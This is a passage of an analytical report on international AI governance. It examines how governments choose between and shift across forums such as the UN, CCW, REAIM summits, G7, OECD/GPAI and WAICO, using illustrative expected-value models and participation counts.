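Among the priorities Xinhua lists for WAICO, training and matching supply with demand come before support for the UN, which suggests a more practical purpose. China has much to supply, including cheap or free models that anyone can download. WAICO could give Chinese companies and agencies a standing channel to governments that want AI but can't afford American products. That would serve China's interests and could also serve the members'. WAICO would then compete more with American suppliers than with the UN.

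It should be easier to tell which reading fits best once WAICO starts work. If it is a caucus, its members should bring common proposals to the UN dialogue in New York in May 2027. If it complements the UN, it should share programmes with Guterres's proposed fund, if governments create it. If it is a competitor, it would put most of its effort into standards and make its help conditional on using them.

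## How do states choose between forums and move issues from one to another?

Most governments choose among existing AI forums rather than creating their own, and many use several at once. At the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Taking part in a forum therefore reveals very little about a government's strategy.

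### A test for shopping and shifting

A government's choice counts as forum shopping if it meets three conditions:

1. At least one other forum could have dealt with the matter, and the government could have used it.
2. The government preferred its forum because of the result it expected there.
3. The government avoided, blocked or left another forum.

Governments seldom admit to the motive in the second condition, so the evidence for it is usually indirect. The clearest sign is that a government accepts a rule in one forum but resists it in another. A government that resists the rule in every forum probably just dislikes it.

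Without the third condition, every state that uses both the OECD and the UN would be a forum shopper.

Regime shifting also requires a lasting change of venue or rules. Helfer's example of patents on medicines qualifies, because pressure from health and human rights bodies helped change how WTO members interpret TRIPS.

### Choosing between three forums

Suppose a government wants a rule that AI developers must submit their most capable systems to outside safety tests. It can propose this in a world assembly, a regional treaty body or a small club of allies. Let V be the value of the likely result to this government, p the chance of agreement, and c the cost of taking part, including staff time and favours owed. The expected value of each forum is

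U = p × V − c

Busch's formula for trade disputes is similar, but there p is the chance that a panel rules for the complainant. Here, p depends on whether other governments agree, so the voting rule matters a lot. All the numbers below are invented.

| Forum | V | p | c | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World assembly, majority vote | 20 | 0.8 | 3 | 13.0 |
| Regional treaty body | 12 | 0.7 | 2 | 6.4 |
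| Small club | 8 | 0.9 | 1 | 6.2 |
| World assembly, consensus, full text | 20 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| World assembly, consensus, weakened text | 6 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.4 |

If the assembly decides by majority, it is easily the best choice because its rule would cover the most developers. Suppose instead that it needs consensus, and that two members that would have lost a vote are each only 50% likely to accept the text. The chance of agreement then falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, which makes the assembly the worst choice. Weakening the text until both members accept it is better for the government than insisting on the full text, but still worse than going to the regional body. Seeking the full text in the assembly would again be as good as going to the regional body only if p rose to 0.47.

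An opponent of the rule has the opposite preference. If the full text would leave it 20 worse off, its expected result under majority voting is 0.8 × (−20) − 3 = −19. Under consensus, it can refuse the text and lose only the 3 it spends on attending. Supporters of a strong rule therefore have a reason to leave a consensus forum, and opponents have a reason to keep the issue there.

A government with enough diplomats could use all three forums, although the example treats them as alternatives. It has to choose only if it is short of staff or if success in one forum would spoil its chances in another. This helps explain why so much activity in AI forums fails the third condition.

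### Two resolutions in one assembly

In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Strategist's *Governing AI in the global disorder* (2024) reports that the resolution took months of US diplomacy and attracted more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. A China-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity followed in July.

Both governments had alternatives to the General Assembly. The United States had the G7, which had published a voluntary code for AI developers the previous October, and China had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative the same month. The General Assembly offered the apparent agreement of 193 states, which these could not. The United States gained broad support for its language on safety, and China gained a text on the subject it cared about most and a leading role among developing countries.

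However, neither government stopped using other forums. The United States continued to work through the G7 and the AI summits, and China co-sponsored the American text. Both were participating in a single forum in the ordinary way and competing to some extent over its agenda.

The gains were also fairly small, because a resolution of this kind is not binding and governments may do little to implement it. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, note that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's AI recommendation in 2021 had worked with UNESCO on the policy tools it proposed.

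By 2026 the United States was much less enthusiastic about the UN. On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, by then the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", in the Security Council or elsewhere. Because his warning applied to every forum, it is better evidence of opposition to international rules than of forum shopping.

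The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents. Choosing a bilateral deal over the Security Council is weak evidence of forum shopping, because incidents between the two leading AI powers are a natural subject for bilateral talks.

### Military AI in three forums

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

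In September 2026, nearly 130 countries at the CCW talks agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, while *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls it heavily watered down. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

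In November, the parties met in Geneva for a review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties start negotiating rules. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Under majority voting, the proposal would very probably have passed.

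The actual outcome closely resembles the weakened text in the example. Løvold reports that supporters first sought negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". During Friday night, the protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, supporters offered to negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected, and by half past three both "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions were gone. The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

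UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the agreement to hold more talks a significant achievement but conceded that others might view it more pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Supporters of a treaty gained two more years of talks, with a possible accord targeted for 2028. Russia and the United States gained more because each can still veto any binding rule.

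The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover a broader subject, including military uses of AI other than weapons. They issue voluntary documents, and a state that dislikes one can decline to endorse it without stopping the others. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, reports how many states endorsed each document:

| Summit | States endorsing the document |
|---|---|
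| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 |

The total for A Coruña includes a few late endorsements. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed by the end of the summit, including Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* (2026). Several delegates and other attendees said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS considers it unclear whether there will be another REAIM summit.

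The General Assembly is the third forum for military AI. It can pass a resolution by majority vote, and 163 states supported one on autonomous weapons in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolution showed how isolated the opponents of a treaty were, but it can't impose a treaty on them.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons met the first two conditions for forum shopping, because they had alternatives to the CCW and good reason to expect more from the General Assembly. But they stayed in the CCW and made repeated concessions to keep Russia and the United States on board, so they were using two forums at once. Løvold concludes that they will now have to look elsewhere. Negotiating a treaty in another forum would be regime shifting, but by late November they had not done so.

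The case that the United States was forum shopping is somewhat stronger. In 2026, it declined to endorse the REAIM document and accepted further talks in the CCW, where it has a veto. It had also promoted its own declaration on military AI. But it attended the REAIM summit, and it may have rejected the text for the same reasons it opposed binding rules in Geneva. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 would also explain why its position hardened.

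There is less evidence about China. It also declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM document, but Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's representative promised to strengthen communication and cooperation with all countries. This promise is too vague to commit China to any particular forum.

### Bargaining inside the Council of Europe

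The negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention show how a government can get much of what it wants without changing forum. The other negotiators wanted the United States to sign, although it is not a member of the Council and took part as an observer. The United States reportedly pressed for a treaty that would cover private companies only where a government chose to include them.

The final text is a compromise. Article 3 applies the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each government must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. A government that prefers voluntary commitments by companies could argue that these meet the requirement.

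The compromise gave the United States and other governments wary of regulation room to decide how strictly to treat their own companies, and it brought the convention more signatures. In the terms of the example, the convention's supporters accepted a lower V in return for a higher p. It is hard to say how much of the compromise was due to American pressure, because the most sensitive talks took place in private.

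The United States had other forums for discussing AI and human rights, but it joined these negotiations, influenced the text and signed the result, so it was neither forum shopping nor forum shifting. It would have been forum shopping if it had refused to take part and promoted a weaker agreement elsewhere.

Governments that did not help draft the convention may be more likely to turn to another forum. Roberts and colleagues note that such governments have refused to ratify earlier Council of Europe conventions, which they considered illegitimate, and have pushed for a UN process instead. Their example is cybercrime. The Council's cybercrime convention dates from 2001, and in December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a separate UN convention that Russia had long promoted. This nearly meets the full test for regime shifting, because the opponents rejected one forum and obtained a rival treaty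 in another. Opposition to the AI convention has not yet led to a similar campaign for a UN treaty.

### Where to write technical standards

A government that wants an international AI standard can go to the ITU, or to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have published AI standards for both products and processes. The ITU's members are governments, though companies also take part. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, and company engineers do much of the drafting.

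These differences can affect which forum a government chooses. Roberts and colleagues point out that companies have the least to gain from strict protections, so they may write weak ones. A government that wants strict standards might therefore prefer the ITU, while one that wants companies to adopt a standard quickly might prefer ISO and IEC. The choice matters even though the standards are voluntary, because legislators can make them compulsory and companies may have to follow them once they become normal practice in an industry.

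The EU and China have both used standards to extend their influence. The EU's draft AI Act left standards bodies to work out details that involved value judgements, which saved legislators work but gave companies more influence over those details. China has spread its technology standards abroad through the Belt and Road Initiative, so it can gain users for them without first winning agreement in the ITU or ISO.

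Neither case shows forum shopping. The EU delegated part of its own law, and China's infrastructure projects are not a forum. Better evidence would be a proposal that failed in ISO and IEC and then reappeared in the ITU, or a government that blocked work in one body while promoting the same work in another. China is an obvious candidate because it has influence in the ITU and companies able to draft standards, but this shows only that it has the opportunity.

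### The G7 talks on access to American models

The American export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models began on 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 summit in Évian, and applied to allies as well as rivals. European governments particularly wanted Mythos to help protect banks and other infrastructure, because it is very good at finding software flaws. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* also describes cyber defence as the main benefit of wider access.

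Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, report that delegates raised the idea of an exemption with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The exemption would restore access for a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* interprets the idea as a compromise that would give allies conditional access and give Washington new leverage, because it would decide who qualified and for what uses.

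The G7 leaders did not settle access. They issued a joint statement on closer AI cooperation, but B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) notes that the G7 has no formal powers. The leaders also agreed to share data, support impartial evaluations and develop common standards for assessing AI models, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026). President Macron expected progress on access within weeks.

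After the summit, officials in Washington made most of the decisions. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies soon wanted to join a "trusted partner" programme that offered access before public release, but The Information's headline, *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, suggests that the rules were unclear.

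Britain's experience shows that the summit gave allies little protection. In September, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). It reversed this position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. The reversal restored Britain's early access, but no G7 rule had required it.

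The allies took the matter to the G7 because the president who could lift the restriction was there, and they had no other forum that could overrule him, so they were not forum shopping. They gained a hearing and a promise of closer cooperation. The United States kept control of access and gained a bargaining tool. It also avoided binding itself in any forum, which is a different strategy from shopping for a favourable one and may be more effective.

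There was no regime shifting either, though the talks could lead to it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the summit to call for a US-led coalition to set international AI rules, and that Canada agreed. The venue would change if such a coalition took over the work on testing methods from the network of AI safety institutes and governments then followed its rules. China would have no part in setting those rules.

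### Breaking deadlock

A choice of forums can be useful. If the CCW were the only place to discuss autonomous weapons, Russia could stop every other government from making progress. Other forums also let governments experiment, as Keohane and Victor recommended for climate policy. The REAIM summits produced documents on military AI in 2023 and 2024 without waiting for the CCW to agree on a mandate.

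The landmine ban is probably the best precedent. In 1996, the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada and other governments then negotiated one outside the CCW, and 122 governments signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. This was a complete case of regime shifting, because supporters left a forum where they expected to fail and created lasting rules in another.

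The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa treaty banning landmines. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain the states that signed it and might discourage others from using such weapons, but it would not bind the countries best able to build them. The REAIM summits also allowed willing governments to go ahead without the others, but fewer were willing in 2026. Because the two largest military powers did not sign, the remaining signatories can't learn whether the summit document's principles would restrain those powers.

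The invented numbers give a rough idea of when leaving a consensus forum is worthwhile. If a separate treaty on autonomous weapons has a 0.9 chance of success and costs 4 to negotiate, slightly more than attending the assembly, its value, V, must exceed (2.4 + 4) / 0.9, or about 7.1, to do better than the weakened consensus text, which was worth 2.4. That threshold is just over a third of the value of a full rule that included the military powers. Governments that think a treaty without Russia and the United States would be worth that much have a reason to start negotiating now, while the others have a reason to wait and see what the CCW produces by 2028.

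## Does a crowded field favour powerful states?

Moving an issue from one forum to another takes diplomats and lawyers, and large governments have more of both. Some scholars conclude that overlapping institutions mainly serve powerful states. Others think weaker states gain from having several places to take a complaint.

### The argument that it does

Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire’s New Clothes*, argue that fragmentation is partly deliberate. Open dominance has become hard to justify, so powerful states protect their position by keeping international law divided among many institutions. This works in three ways:

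- Narrow institutions make coalitions harder to build. Suppose one country wants cheaper computing power and another wants protection for its citizens' data. In a broad negotiation, each could support the other's demand. If one forum deals only with chips and another only with data, they have nothing to trade.
- Unclear boundaries make the system expensive to repair, because courts and other legal bodies have to work out how all the rules fit together.
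- A system that looks unplanned has no obvious author, so powerful states escape blame for its faults.

Another advantage, which Alter and Raustiala quote from the same article, is that a powerful state can abandon a forum, or threaten to, if the other members refuse its demands. The threat is more credible when a friendlier forum already exists.

Drezner (2009), in *The power and peril of international regime complexity*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that powerful states planned the complexity. A single clear rule helps weaker states because everyone knows what to expect and can see when a large state breaks it. When several rules compete, a large state can usually claim to be following one of them. Compliance also becomes more expensive because states need people who understand all the rules. Large foreign ministries employ such specialists, but many developing countries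 have few. Some hire Western law firms to fill the gap, which Drezner notes strains their budgets.

A case from Alter and Meunier's symposium on regime complexity fits this argument. The European Parliament had no role in the WTO, but it had to approve the EU's bilateral trade agreements, and it used this power to demand human rights conditions. Weaker countries found these hard to veto when they faced the EU alone. The conditions may well have been good, so a result that favours the powerful isn't necessarily bad.

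Viola explains in *US Strategies of Institutional Adaptation in the Face of Hegemonic Decline* why the United States might move cooperation out of universal bodies and into small groups of like-minded states. Outsiders can join later, but only on the group's terms. Pax Silica is probably the closest example in AI. Its later partners joined six months after its founding declaration. At the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize, speakers said many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. China may be following a similar strategy. Benvenisti argues in *International Law in the Age of Bilateralism* that both countries now prefer webs of bilateral agreements.

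The claim that powerful states benefit from a crowded field has better support than the claim that they planned one. Alter and Raustiala list several causes of overlap that require no plan, such as that adding an institution is often easier than reforming an old one, and that officials may not know which rules their predecessors agreed to. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the UN Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, so the United States also let it go ahead.

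### More points of entry

The standard example of weaker states gaining from overlap between forums is developing countries using health bodies to challenge patent rules. Drezner considers those gains short-lived and cites the charity Oxfam, which concluded in 2006 that little had changed since the Doha Declaration. But Oxfam was campaigning for cheaper medicines and wrote only five years after the declaration, so its conclusion doesn't settle what the long-run effect was.

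Election monitoring is a less flattering example. In the same symposium, Judith Kelley describes how Kenya's government invited Commonwealth observers in 1992, expecting them to be sympathetic, and refused the US-based Carter Center. After Zimbabwe's 2002 election, a government-controlled newspaper reported that 24 of 33 foreign observer teams had judged the vote generally free and fair. It argued that the minority should accept the majority's verdict. Neither country was powerful, but both governments benefited from having many monitors to choose from, though their voters probably did not.

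Weaker states may gain more when powerful ones compete for their support. Benvenisti and Downs treat powerful states largely as a group with a shared interest in fragmentation, but the United States and China are rivals in AI. Both offer other governments training or money, and Kazakhstan has joined both countries' initiatives. Both would have less reason to make such offers if a single body governed AI.

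Benedetta Girardi of HCSS, a Dutch research institute, argues that small and middle powers can help shape a fragmented order if they work together. But Benvenisti and Downs argue that fragmentation makes working together harder.

### When each side should be right

A simple model shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose a small state wants powerful states to share computing power with poorer countries. Let q be the chance that any one forum adopts a text calling for this, n the number of forums in which the small state can campaign, and r the chance that powerful states act on a text once a forum has adopted it. If the forums decide independently, the chance of success is

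S = r × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

The numbers below are invented, based on the assumption that powerful states are much more likely to act on a text from a single authoritative forum than on one of several competing texts.

| Situation | q | n | r | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One authoritative forum | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Five forums, staff for all of them | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Five forums, staff for two | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

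The small state's chance of getting a text adopted somewhere rises from 0.2 with one forum to 0.67 with five, but each text counts for less. To do as well as it would with one forum, it needs an r of at least 0.24 if it can staff all five and 0.44 if it can staff only two. The model overstates the small state's chances across several forums, because a government that opposes the text in one will probably oppose it in the others.

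A crowded field should therefore favour powerful states, as Benvenisti, Downs and Drezner argue, when small states lack staff and powerful states can ignore texts they dislike. The opposite view should hold when small states can share the work, for example by having one member of a regional group follow a forum for the rest, or when powerful states need their support.

The answer also depends on how the single forum would have made decisions. If a powerful state could veto everything, q would be close to zero and almost any second forum would help developing countries. If the forum decided by majority, developing countries would have the votes to adopt what they wanted, and they would lose more if its work were divided among several bodies.

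### Who takes part in AI governance

The best-known figures on participation are in the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body counted how many states were party to seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD AI principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
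- GPAI's ministerial declaration (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

Seven states were party to all of them and 118 to none.

| Initiatives joined | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

The regional differences are very large.

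| UN regional group | States | Party to none |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The choice of initiatives guaranteed part of this result. Only G7 members could be party to the G7 statement, so only they could be party to all seven initiatives. Without that statement, nine states would have been party to every initiative, because the two states that were party to six must have been missing only the G7 statement. The number of states party to none would still be 118, since every G7 member was also party to other initiatives.

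The figure of 118 depends more on what the advisory body left out. The body excluded UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and it did not count a state as a participant merely because it belonged to the EU or the African Union. Including UNESCO's recommendation would have reduced the figure to almost zero. The count therefore supports the claim that most developing countries were absent from the prominent initiatives outside the UN, most of which richer countries had started. That claim is narrower than the body's statement that "whole parts of the world" had been left out of international conversations on AI.

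The count is also a poor measure of power. China has far more influence than Canada over how AI develops, yet Canada was party to all seven initiatives and China to three at most, because it was outside the OECD, the G7, GPAI and the Council of Europe drafting group. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the advisory body, cites its count in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) but argues that a few private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI. Joining all seven initiatives would not give a government control over those companies.

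### Attendance since 2024

More states now have somewhere to discuss AI. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the UN dialogue in July 2026. That is more than twice the 75 that the advisory body counted as party to at least one initiative. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at nearly 170 states. By either figure, more than 20 UN members did not attend, although the meeting was open to all of them.

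Attending a two-day meeting takes less commitment than endorsing a text, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. Wide attendance wasn't entirely new either. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reports participants from around 170 countries at an ITU event in Geneva a year earlier, though that figure includes companies, researchers and campaign groups as well as governments.

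WAICO has also brought in states that were not part of the earlier initiatives. Ten African countries were among the 29 that signed its founding agreement. Only six African countries were party to any initiative in the 2024 count, so at least four of the ten must have been party to none. They gained a place in an organization, but one of the two leading AI powers had designed it, so their membership fits both sides of the argument.

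In a count of 163 delegations, a single diplomat from a small embassy counts the same as a large team of lawyers and engineers. Drezner's argument is about this difference, so attendance totals can't test it. A better test would compare how many people each government sent and how many of the parallel sessions they could cover. Delegates' rank can also be misleading. More than 60 ministers came to Geneva, but a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke for the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry and apparently saw little need to send anyone more senior.

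Some barriers are practical. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* calls for visa help for participants from developing countries and for continued online and regional consultations, which would let people contribute without travelling to Geneva or New York.

### What governments asked for

The consultations before the UN dialogue lasted six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions that countries need to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

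The ranking doesn't mean governments are indifferent to safety. The questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its submission, asked respondents to choose up to four themes, so the ranking probably reflects how often each group chose each theme. Many governments may have chosen both. Developing countries are a large majority of UN members, so a ranking that counts governments equally would tend to reflect their priorities even if most rich countries disagreed.

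The split may not simply be between rich and poor countries, though. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society submitted more than any other group. Many people in developing countries may therefore have priorities that differ from their governments'. The governments' statements in Geneva also suggest that wealth is not the only divide. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, or in Japan's. Uruguay, like the EU and Australia, did refer to human rights law. Access to AI technology was the clearest recurring theme.

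### From attendance to influence

There is some evidence that developing countries' priorities reach the final texts. A small state can influence how others later describe a meeting by chairing it. The dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote its summary, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists persistent divides in computing power, data and skills among the summary's four areas of emerging agreement. The Paris summit's statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) also put reducing digital divides first in its list of priorities, whereas the Bletchley summit had concentrated on frontier risk.

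But neither text shows that developing countries caused the change. France, which hosted the Paris summit, had its own reasons to emphasize access and investment, and the United States refused to endorse the result. Capacity-building is also among the easiest demands to include in a text, because a general call for more of it commits nobody to pay. The evidence of influence would be more convincing if a developing country had proposed something that a powerful state initially resisted but later paid for or changed its behaviour to accommodate.

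By that standard, even rich allies have limited influence. The other six states with a perfect score in the advisory body's count could not overrule the United States on access to Anthropic's models. Developing countries have less to bargain with. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, leaving roughly 10% for everyone else. Most of the computing power that governments asked for in Geneva would therefore have to come from these two countries, and the dialogue's mandate does not oblige either of them to share it.

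## Can any organization coordinate the others?

None of the bodies that deal with AI can order the others to divide up the work or stop duplicating it. A coordinator would have to rely on persuasion and practical help, or on a merger that both sides accept. The most plausible candidates are the OECD, which already administers AI projects for other groups of governments, and the UN, which is open to every state.

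### How orchestration works

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal developed the theory of orchestration with several colleagues. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) describes a chain of three actors. An orchestrator finds and supports an intermediary that already shares its goal, and the intermediary influences a target whose behaviour the orchestrator wants to change.

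Some governments wanted to remain the only ones allowed to report disease outbreaks on their territory. The World Health Organization (WHO) had no power to overrule them, but the internet allowed it to work with new networks that spread information about outbreaks. By the time governments noticed, the networks had proved useful during the SARS epidemic, and governments approved them.

An orchestrator can give intermediaries material support, such as money or data, or offer guidance, formal approval or political endorsement. Convening a meeting takes few resources and lets the orchestrator find intermediaries and introduce them to one another. Attaching conditions to its support gives the orchestrator some influence over an intermediary, but it can't punish one that loses interest.

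Under delegation, by contrast, a principal gives an agent authority to act on its behalf, pays and monitors the agent, and can take the authority back. Under command, the governor makes binding rules that apply directly to the target. The chapter *Orchestration* (2015) distinguishes orchestration from both by calling it indirect and soft, which suggests a grid with two dimensions, direct or indirect and hard or soft.

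| | Dealing with the target directly | Working through a third party |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding control** | Command: the EU's AI Act | Delegation: a city pays a company to run its water supply |
| **Voluntary cooperation** | Collaboration: AI companies' pledges at the Seoul summit | Orchestration: the WHO and the outbreak networks |

When a principal delegates, it chooses an agent for its ability, and the usual problem is that the agent could do the job but doesn't. Many cities that had privatized their water supply found that the companies neglected maintenance, and some took the service back. An orchestrator has to choose an intermediary that shares its goals, so orchestration usually fails because the intermediary is willing but unable to do the job. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors supported multi-ethnic groups that wanted reconciliation, but people on all sides despised those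 groups for refusing to take sides.

Orchestration needs shared goals and intermediaries that are willing and capable. It suits organizations that have little authority of their own and many members that could block a formal decision, as most international bodies do. It works badly when the intermediary would have to act against its own interests. For example, early modern governments that relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes had particular trouble taxing the notables themselves.

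Abbott and colleagues argue that where delegation is impossible, orchestration should be compared with no governance at all, and that even fairly ineffective orchestration may be better than that. They also warn that orchestration can decay into a pretence of activity, which critics call "bluewashing" when the UN is the orchestrator.

### The OECD's merger with the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD has reduced overlap most clearly through its merger with GPAI. The OECD already hosted GPAI's secretariat, but centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw GPAI's expert working groups. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), this left other members with little say over the work. It also made the work hard to fund, because one government can't easily give money to another government's research centre.

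Participants disagreed about GPAI's purpose too. Many experts expected to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that GPAI should only develop practical tools for policies made elsewhere. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network defined AI, developed a way to classify AI systems and created a project to track AI incidents.

The hosting agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members failed to negotiate a replacement and extended the existing agreement by six months. In a concept note, GPAI (2024) describes two options from a working group: keep GPAI's structure but move the secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. GPAI's executive council chose the merger in March 2024 and approved the final terms on 26 June, four days before the extension ran out.

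Under these terms, all OECD and GPAI members belong to the partnership on an equal footing and decide by consensus. A single secretariat at the OECD serves them all, which avoids having two that overlap. Countries outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, compared with about €54,000 for the old secretariat. They are not fully equal, though, because the partnership's budget is part of the OECD's overall budget, which the OECD's own members adopt.

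The OECD and GPAI had many members in common, which probably made their merger much easier. The OECD (2024) counted 44 countries in the merged partnership. Since the OECD had 38 members and GPAI had 28 member states, 22 states must have belonged to both (38 + 28 − 44), giving an overlap coefficient of 22/28, or 0.79. Most of GPAI's governments were supporting two organizations with similar work and could agree to combine them. The OECD and WAICO have no members in common, so they could hardly merge in the same way.

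In February 2026, GPAI (2026) welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, bringing its membership to 46 countries and the EU. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists an active role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights" among the conditions for membership. Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that the existing members interpret this condition flexibly.

The merger removed one overlap by putting both programmes under the same secretariat. It was not orchestration, because the OECD did not support GPAI as a separate intermediary. The reporting framework that the OECD runs for the G7 is a better test of the theory.

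### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023, the G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks and helping users recognize AI-generated content. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 committed to monitor, with the OECD's support, how organizations applied the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and began accepting reports in February 2025.

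The questionnaire covers how organizations test for risks, secure their systems, document them for users, handle incidents, mark AI-generated content, invest in safety research and serve wider social goals. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 24 reports. Japanese organizations submitted nine of them and American ones seven. Canadian and German organizations submitted two each, and South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark accounted for the other four. Eighteen of the organizations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first round, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

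An organization may report under the framework only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so developers based there can't report. The framework therefore can't give the G7 a full picture of frontier AI, however many American companies take part.

The first reports were also hard to compare, partly because they ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users. Bogen and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength because it let very different organizations take part, but also as a weakness because readers could not easily tell whose practices were better.

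The OECD (2026) launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026, on the margins of a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris.

| | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2025 | May 2026 |
| Reports | 25 in 2025 | 31 from June to September 2026 |
| Questions | 39, mostly open-ended | Several combine tick boxes with written answers |
| Main audience | Large model developers | Also small companies and organizations that use AI built by others |
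| New subject | | AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence |

Interest in the first version had stalled. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, a campaign group in the process's community of partners, still listed 25 reporting organizations on 4 May 2026. The new version drew more reports in four months than the first did in 2025, though some may come from organizations that had reported before.

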